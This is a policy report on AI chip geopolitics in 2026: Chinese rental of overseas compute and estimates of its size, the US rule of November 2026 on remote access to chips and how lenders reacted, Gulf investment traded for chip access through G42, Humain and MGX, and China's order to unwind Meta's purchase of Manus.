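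The main burden on host countries is electricity demand. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of 200 each. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that these are approved projects, some still under construction, so the figure describes a possible future load. Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that the boom is already straining grids in the region. Cooling can also use a lot of water in a hot climate, and people in Johor complain of pylons and noise.

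A grid company has to build for this demand years in advance, and the demand may not come. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for large amounts of power early to lock in the price, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients. They expect the profit to outweigh any penalty for unused power. The manager thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new American rule. This is one anonymous opinion, but if Chinese customers do move their work to another country, the host could be left with power lines and substations it does not need.

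### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The widest published range runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, built the two ends in different ways. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure starts from all the advanced chips sold and removes those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

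1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 come to about 20 million H100-equivalents.
2. Without the chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent out computing power, about 16 million remain.
3. American frontier labs use about 5 million of these, which leaves 11 million.
4. An adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers brings the total to about 9 million.

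Chinese companies would reach the upper figure only if they rented every available chip. King expects the true number to be close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. It could also be below the lower figure, because reports of large deals can include capacity that is not yet running.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles, estimates all the compute available to Chinese companies, first from supply and then from demand. The supply count adds up four sources:

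| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest source in this count, making up more than a third of the total. ChinaTalk estimated the figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, giving each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, then scaled up the sum to allow for unreported clusters. The site that adds the most uncertainty is one in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance.

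The second article reaches almost the same total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk puts the chips needed to answer users' requests at 237,000 H100-equivalents running without a break. Chips in service stand idle nearly half the time, so this work needs about 431,000. Training adds 128,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

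(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. If 10% of chips were in use instead of 20%, the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 431,000 and the 128,000 already include chips that are idle for part of the day or year. The work would keep about 271,000 chips busy on average, and dividing that number by 0.20 gives only 1.4 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

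These ranges are wide mainly because the companies that know the answer do not publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. No American law required them to find out, and a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a broker. Journalists learn of the large contracts but give small neoclouds little attention. A contract may cover chips arriving over several years, so analysts have to guess how many are running now.

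Percentages vary even more because analysts divide by different totals. King writes that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise China's compute by more than 60%, which implies a stock of about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled chips, and the same rentals would add 37% to that total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose figures Garcia Herrero cites, estimates that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese companies rent between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents. They probably get more compute from renting than from smuggling, and perhaps as much as from all the chips China has made.

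### The American rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on the day it was published, but the Bureau can still change it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. In the rule, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, because an executive order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

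The rule makes the licence requirement for advanced chips depend on who will use them, without defining renting as exporting. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide a significant volume of compute to certain customers. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by asking no questions.

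**The threshold.** A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million in aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Nvidia's B200 is about two and a half times as powerful, so around 300 of them, or 38 servers of eight chips each, reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia are more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are about fifty times.

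A customer can still train a large model below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. The biggest models of late 2026 need far more compute than V3 did.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau adds up the compute of data centres that share resources and balance workloads as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. The law firm advises operators to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

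Customers who rent chips are classified in the same way as those who buy them, by whether they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese.

A data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese customer, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

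Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, do not need a licence. The Bureau exempts them because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommender systems.

A separate licence requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file the required reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, which must wait for a licence. Exempt companies are still subject to the restriction on serving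 Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. It can also blacklist foreign companies that take part in evasion, or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. The rule does not define toleration, so a host government cannot know in advance how much inspection will satisfy Washington.

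Two other parts of the rule matter less for rentals. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers in the affected countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rule also formally rescinds the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, as far as the fellow knew, this had never happened before with a Bureau rule.

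### Lenders, prices and release schedules in the first weeks

Banks reacted before any data centre had to close. A day before the rule took effect, Dina (2026) reported in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that by late November four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bloomberg reported no cancellations.

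Lenders are concerned because a neocloud repays its loan from rent, and without a licence it may have no chips to rent out or may lose its main customer. *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, describes Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia are developing together. Zankore signed for a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. Its lenders now want to know whether it can legally import the chips and rent them out, and what would happen if Washington delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Efforts to bring in other banks have stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money.

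Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told Reuters that some lenders may soon refuse to release funds for chips until the borrower shows a US licence. Data-centre owners may ask tenants to name the final users and report any change. Banks and landlords would then do part of the Bureau's work, with a strong motive to do it well because their own money is at risk. Their checks also extend beyond the five countries. Lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

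Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, though nearly all of that came before the rule. Lending has not collapsed since then, and Nvidia has made some loans safer by offering guarantees and promising to rent capacity itself. Operators in Asia are also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. One index of rental prices for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but it is small, and AI shares were falling in the same weeks.

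Chinese developers expect delays. Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that this could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. The rule may not cut off all access, because it includes licences, a threshold and an exemption, but the estimate suggests that Moonshot could not quickly replace the chips it uses overseas with chips in China. Z.AI had hoped to release its next large model by the end of 2026, but one source said that the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing others from training on their models' answers.

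### The case for the rule, and the objections

Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but let the same customer rent it. Renting is enough for most of the uses that worry US officials, including training frontier models and analysing intelligence, although weapons that must work without a network need their own chips. If Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, as estimated, controls on sales alone miss one of their largest sources of compute.

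Tan also argues that closing the rental market should make US export licences more valuable in bargaining with China, because permission to buy an H200 is worth less to a Chinese company that can rent a Blackwell in Johor. The United States has used these licences to obtain concessions from China, including access to rare earths. Others reply that a government can use such a threat only once, and that China may retaliate. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted rare-earth exports, and the two sides then suspended both measures. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened to respond to the new rule as well. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

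Enforcement is the most serious practical difficulty. A customer can rent through a shell company, disguise its location with a virtual private network or divide a training run among several providers. Dividing the work is the least promising method on a large scale. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to rent a million H100-equivalents in lots of 760. A false identity is far more useful, because one undetected front company could rent thousands of chips at a single site. The Bureau already struggles to check hardware exports, according to American government auditors, so most of the work of identifying customers will fall on the providers, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

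The recommender exemption creates a similar problem, since the same chips can rank videos and train models. An inspector would have to examine the workload, which cloud companies generally say they do not monitor. The size of a cluster can help show whether a claimed use is plausible. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that all of China's recommender systems need the equivalent of 30,000 H100s running continuously, and that much of this work runs on other hardware. A data centre's claim to need 50,000 B200s for recommendations would therefore be suspect.

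The rule also appears to have a loophole inside the United States. A sale to an American data centre is not an export, so the Bureau has little power over what the buyer rents out. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover rentals from data centres both in the United States and abroad, but it has not become law. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Some American officials might welcome that, because a Chinese developer would be easier to monitor if it trained its models in Virginia rather than Johor. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers.

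American companies stand to lose sales, but fewer if other customers take the chips. Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use its hardware stay tied to American technology, and that shutting them out would help Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers now have few AI chips to export, and Garcia Herrero reports that leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below the H100. A Malaysian operator that loses ByteDance is therefore more likely to look for an American tenant than to install Chinese chips. Nvidia's argument will be stronger if China's production catches up while Malaysian buyers are still waiting for American licences.

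## Gulf money exchanged for chips and a place in the industry

Malaysian data-centre operators now have to apply to Washington for advanced chips, but G42, the main AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has been able to import them without a licence since July 2026. By then the UAE had invested heavily in American AI, cut its AI ties with China and helped the United States in its war with Iran. Saudi Arabia is seeking a similar deal but has made less progress.

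### How much of the money has moved

Gulf sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, buy shares in American AI laboratories and help pay for data centres in the United States. Gulf states also build campuses at home with American partners.

The largest figures in the news are non-binding pledges. In 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion and later raised this to almost $1 trillion, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) spoke of $500 billion over a decade. These sums cover many industries besides AI. Commitments are firmer because they are signed, but the money can take years to arrive.

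MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by the sovereign fund Mubadala and G42, closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the fund has invested in 14 companies, so part of the $49 billion is spent and investors have yet to hand over the rest. *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜) cites a Bloomberg report that foreign pension funds and other institutions contributed, and that Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale.

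In 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that it also joined a $20 billion round for xAI and a second Anthropic round of $65 billion. These totals include all investors, and MGX's own share is much smaller. The $65 billion also included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, and committed another $5 billion to expand it.

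The other Gulf funds have smaller or less visible holdings. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* lists the QIA among Anthropic's investors. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn reported in June that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds were putting billions of dollars into the stock-market listing of SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025.

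Two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, have large stakes in the same companies. GIC and the American firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February (GIC, 2026). GIC was also one of six leaders of the $65 billion round in May, and it names Temasek and MGX as significant investors in that round.

| Investor | Pledged or planned | Signed | Bought or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | More than $100 billion in assets | $49 billion from investors in its fund; $5 billion more for Aligned, with partners | Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Databricks; Aligned, with partners |
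| QIA | $500 billion in the United States, in all industries | No comparable figure | Shares in Anthropic |
| PIF and Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to $667 million in loans to Humain | AMD chips in service in Saudi Arabia |
| GIC and Temasek | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Shares in Anthropic |

### G42's break with China

In its early years, G42 worked as readily with Chinese companies as with American ones. It used Huawei equipment, ran Covid-19 testing with BGI and vaccine trials with Sinopharm, and held shares in ByteDance through an investment fund. In January 2024, the US House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, which denied the committee's allegations.

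G42 was already moving away from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later, G42 said it had given up its Chinese shareholdings. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so Abu Dhabi may still have had money invested in China.

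In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42, which hardly needed the cash, gained an American partner that could vouch for it in Washington and a first route to American chips.

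### The campus near Abu Dhabi

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium that includes American partners. The White House said the UAE had promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

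The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States. It is to cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The whole campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

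Washington released the chips slowly. It gave the first approvals in autumn 2025 for American companies' projects in the UAE, reportedly after the Emiratis had planned to invest an equal sum in the United States. Microsoft said that November that it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the country and had licences for another 60,400. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so the two amounts come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

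On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Washington had previously opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf, according to The American Bazaar. If a GB300 processor counts as two and a half H100s, as a B200 does, each company's allowance was about 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a per cent of the world's AI compute at the time.

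In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable treatment under American export rules. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips and servers, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the change only widens access to conditional licence exceptions. Other Emirati companies have to apply for approval, and the approvals for G42 and Core42 are temporary.

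The first two buildings of the campus, finished in December 2026, will provide 200 megawatts, 4% of the original plan. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test it before it goes into service. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that the same developer will soon deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

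Official announcements give permissions and building milestones, but no running total of chips delivered. Humain's plans allow a rough estimate of how many the two buildings could hold. It expects about 27,000 processors to need 84 megawatts:

27,000 ÷ 84 ≈ 320 processors per megawatt, and 320 × 200 ≈ 64,000 processors.

At two and a half H100s each, that would be 160,000 H100-equivalents. The finished 5-gigawatt campus would hold 25 times as many.

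### What each side gave and could take back

| Who gave it | What they gave | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Licence-free chips for G42 and Core42 | Yes, for future chips. The approvals end on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security acts |
| American companies | Chips, cloud services, a stake in G42 and a partnership in the campus | They could stop at the end of a phase or sell their shares. Recovering installed equipment would be hard |
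| UAE | An end to AI ties with China | Yes, but G42 would have to rebuild its systems and would probably lose its American chips |
| UAE | Investment in American laboratories and data centres | It can withhold new money. To recover the old, it has to find a buyer |
| UAE | Land, electricity and buildings for the campus | It controls the site, but closing it would destroy the project it wants |
| UAE | Help in the war with Iran | Only future help |

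The approvals end in April 2027 unless the Bureau acts. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives that date, which is less than a year after the rule took effect. The UAE has therefore made large, lasting changes in exchange for a permission it must get renewed.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described a common problem for foreign investors. A mining company can demand good terms before it invests in a mine, but the host government can change them afterwards. Emirati investors in American data centres face the same risk, as do American companies with equipment in Abu Dhabi. The UAE gets less leverage from hosting that equipment, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and their replacements also come from the United States.

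### Humain's smaller bargain

Saudi Arabia had fewer Chinese ties to cut at Humain because the company was new. Humain signed up American partners quickly, and Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI among them. In November 2025 Washington authorised Humain to buy 35,000 chips, less than 6% of the 600,000 the company announced plans to buy that same day, according to KFGO.

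Some of the capacity now exists. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that AMD processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. Humain announced the expansion with Nvidia, of up to 84 megawatts, in October. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation should start by the end of the year and continue in 2027, and that Humain did not give the contract's value.

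Humain's financing shows how pledges can shrink before they become contracts. In January 2026 it signed a non-binding framework with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund for up to 4.5 billion riyals ($1.2 billion). In November the two signed loans for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the breakdown. Up to $293 million is for processors that need 25 megawatts, or about 8,000 of them at the ratio used above. Up to $373 million is for power lines and substations that could one day supply 1 gigawatt, forty times what those processors need.

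The lender is a state fund, so these loans don't bring in the outside capital Humain wants. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions of dollars while the kingdom restrains its spending. It also reports that Humain could have difficulty finding customers.

The United States can take back more from Humain than Humain can from the United States. The July 2026 upgrade applied only to the UAE, so Humain, a Saudi company, still depends on licences. If the United States stopped granting them, Humain would have a grid connection but little hardware to power. Saudi Arabia could withhold investment or turn to Chinese suppliers, but China has few AI chips to export.

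### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has also been attacked.

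Six people familiar with the UAE's plans for a single campus of 26 square kilometres told Reuters in September that the country was revising them. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably be spread across sites around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, which fits the completion of the first buildings in December. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. Many sites will probably cost more to protect and power than one.

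Physical damage has been limited so far, but the war weakened the Gulf's claim to be a safe place for expensive equipment. Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official, told Reuters the conflict had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. An American company can reduce its exposure by spreading its servers over several countries, but the UAE can't move the campus out of range.

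The closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened the oil and gas income that funded the investments. Qatar was the most exposed because all its liquefied gas exports pass through the strait. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send part of their oil by pipeline to ports outside it. In May 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of American shares, and its headline suggested that the fund was short of cash.

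MGX, by contrast, kept investing and raising money after the war began. It co-led OpenAI's round in March, joined Anthropic's in May and closed its $49 billion fund in July. In October the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, described the partnership as "stronger and more determined than ever", as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*. An ambassador would be expected to say so, but the investments support the claim. Large projects in Saudi Arabia were already facing cuts before the war, so the war can explain only part of Humain's search for outside money. Epoch AI forecast in April that a crisis in the strait would probably not derail the wider buildout, and that has been correct so far.

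### What the money buys

Investors in Anthropic get very little control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share sale, a company run by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the other shareholders, including MGX, the QIA and Singapore's funds, cannot outvote the founders even together. An independent trust elects a majority of the directors. MGX can get a board seat when it buys a larger share of a company. It owns 15% of TikTok's American joint venture and has a director there.

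A stake in an AI laboratory does not bring chips either. GIC and Temasek are among Anthropic's most important investors, yet in November 2026 the United States made Singapore one of the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Singapore's funds invest for profit and did not offer their money as part of a chip deal, so the case does not show what such an offer would achieve. But it suggests that shareholdings alone have little influence on the officials who write the export rules.

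Gulf governments offered money for chips and a place in the industry, and most of the resulting compute is for American users. The preliminary UAE agreement set aside 80% of the chips for American companies. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest expansion are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that Qatar may import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 200,000 for data centres run by American companies, though Washington had not published the terms. If these shares hold, the Gulf states will control the use of a minority of the chips on their soil and earn rent from the rest.

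Political access is harder to measure. When the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE in July 2026, it cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, according to Freifeld. American statistics that count only stakes of at least 10% put the figure in the tens of billions, so the trillion probably includes shares, bonds and other holdings. The department also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, treats that help as the main reason for the decision. The timing supports this reading. The UAE promised the investments in the spring of 2025 and received permission for 35,000 chips that November, but G42 got general access only after the war had begun.

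Private business ties have also raised suspicion. In May 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company the Trump family partly owns. The chip agreement followed two weeks later. *The New York Times* investigated both deals that September and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. The White House denied any connection.

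The financial return is the clearest benefit. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake, based on the closing price on 19 November 2026.

### Whether capital gives leverage or deepens dependence

AI companies need more money than most investors can supply. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. A state fund can invest tens of billions and wait years for a return, and the Gulf states can add land and energy. MGX has also invested in competing laboratories, so it does not depend on any one of them succeeding. On this view, American companies that rely on Gulf capital have a reason to lobby Washington for Gulf access to chips, much as, in Hirschman's account, Bulgaria's exporters had a reason to keep Germany content.

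This leverage has been modest because Gulf money was not very hard to replace in 2026. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, while MGX plans to invest at most $10 billion a year. In November, investors ordered almost seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale. A Gulf fund that stayed away would have missed the gain, and other investors would have taken its place. The threat to withhold money would be stronger if investors became cautious while the laboratories still had leases to pay.

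The UAE has no comparable substitute for American chips. It also relies on American models, and owning a stake in a developer does not guarantee access to them. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, and the company switched them off worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Emirati users lost access even though MGX was already an Anthropic shareholder.

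Dependence can still be a reasonable choice. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, lists alignment with one of the two AI superpowers among four ways for a middle power to gain more control over AI. It regards dependence on American or Chinese technology as unavoidable for other countries, so they can decide only how to use that dependence. The UAE will soon have a large data centre that only American suppliers could have equipped. It also owns shares in several leading AI laboratories, which it could sell if relations soured.

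The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that G42 has a plan to go further and become an American company. This could settle its chip licences more firmly than another temporary approval would. It would also bring the UAE's most important AI company more fully under American law.

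## Companies, skills and military technology that cross through third countries

If G42 becomes an American company, it will have changed countries to work with American partners, as Manus did before it. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta bought it that December. Its software and many of the engineers behind it passed from a Chinese company to an American one through Singapore, though no chips changed hands. In April 2026 China ordered the two companies to undo the sale.

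Know-how can also pass through a third country without a sale, such as when universities and companies run joint projects, when engineers change employers, or when a Chinese company trains a model abroad and brings it home.

### How Manus became Singaporean and then American

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or building a website. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, a directory of law firms, the product originated at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, set up in 2022. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singaporean company, also called Butterfly Effect, followed around 2023. After releasing Manus in March 2025, the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

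Chinese technology companies often move abroad to reach foreign investors and escape conflicting Chinese and American rules. Manus had already run into the American rules. In spring 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury then asked Benchmark whether new restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI applied to the deal.

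Benchmark's lawyers thought they did not. They argued that Manus was not really based in China because it had a parent company in the Cayman Islands and staff in several countries. They also called it a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, including those of Anthropic and Alibaba. The second argument was open to doubt, because Manus fine-tuned some of those models and its chief scientist claimed "emergent capabilities" for the agent.

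Singapore's trade minister, Gan (2026), told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* that the competition authority was not reviewing Manus's sale to Meta. Companies in Singapore do not have to notify the authority of a merger, and Meta and Manus had not done so. The authority can step in if a merger threatens competition in Singapore, but it had seen no sign of that.

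### How China undid the sale

China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus under its rules on exports, technology, data and investment. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, points out that export and data rules would not have let officials reverse a change of ownership. The security review of foreign investment does allow this, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, used it to prohibit the purchase and require the parties to cancel it, as CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) reported. O'Melveny calls this the first completed deal that China has ordered companies to unwind under its 2021 review rules.

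Those rules cover direct and indirect investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a company. Chambers infers that officials treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. On that reading, China's claim depended on where the technology was developed, not where the company was incorporated. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer in Beijing, reaches a similar conclusion. Both accounts are inferences, because the order is a single sentence that gives no reasons. Chinese law allows no appeal.

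| Date | Government | What it did | Ground for its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | United States | Asked Benchmark about its investment | The investor was American, and the start-up might count as Chinese |
| February 2026 | Singapore | Left the sale alone | Power over mergers that harm competition in Singapore |
| April 2026 | China | Ordered the sale cancelled | National security, probably because the technology came from China |

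The founders' nationality is not among the published grounds, though it may have helped China to enforce the order. Beijing could not seize shares in a Singaporean company, but it could put pressure on the sellers and the buyer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. Later reports called this a ban, but Chambers notes that the newspaper described it as guidance, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Semafor suggested that Meta might not want to risk the billions of dollars it earns from China.

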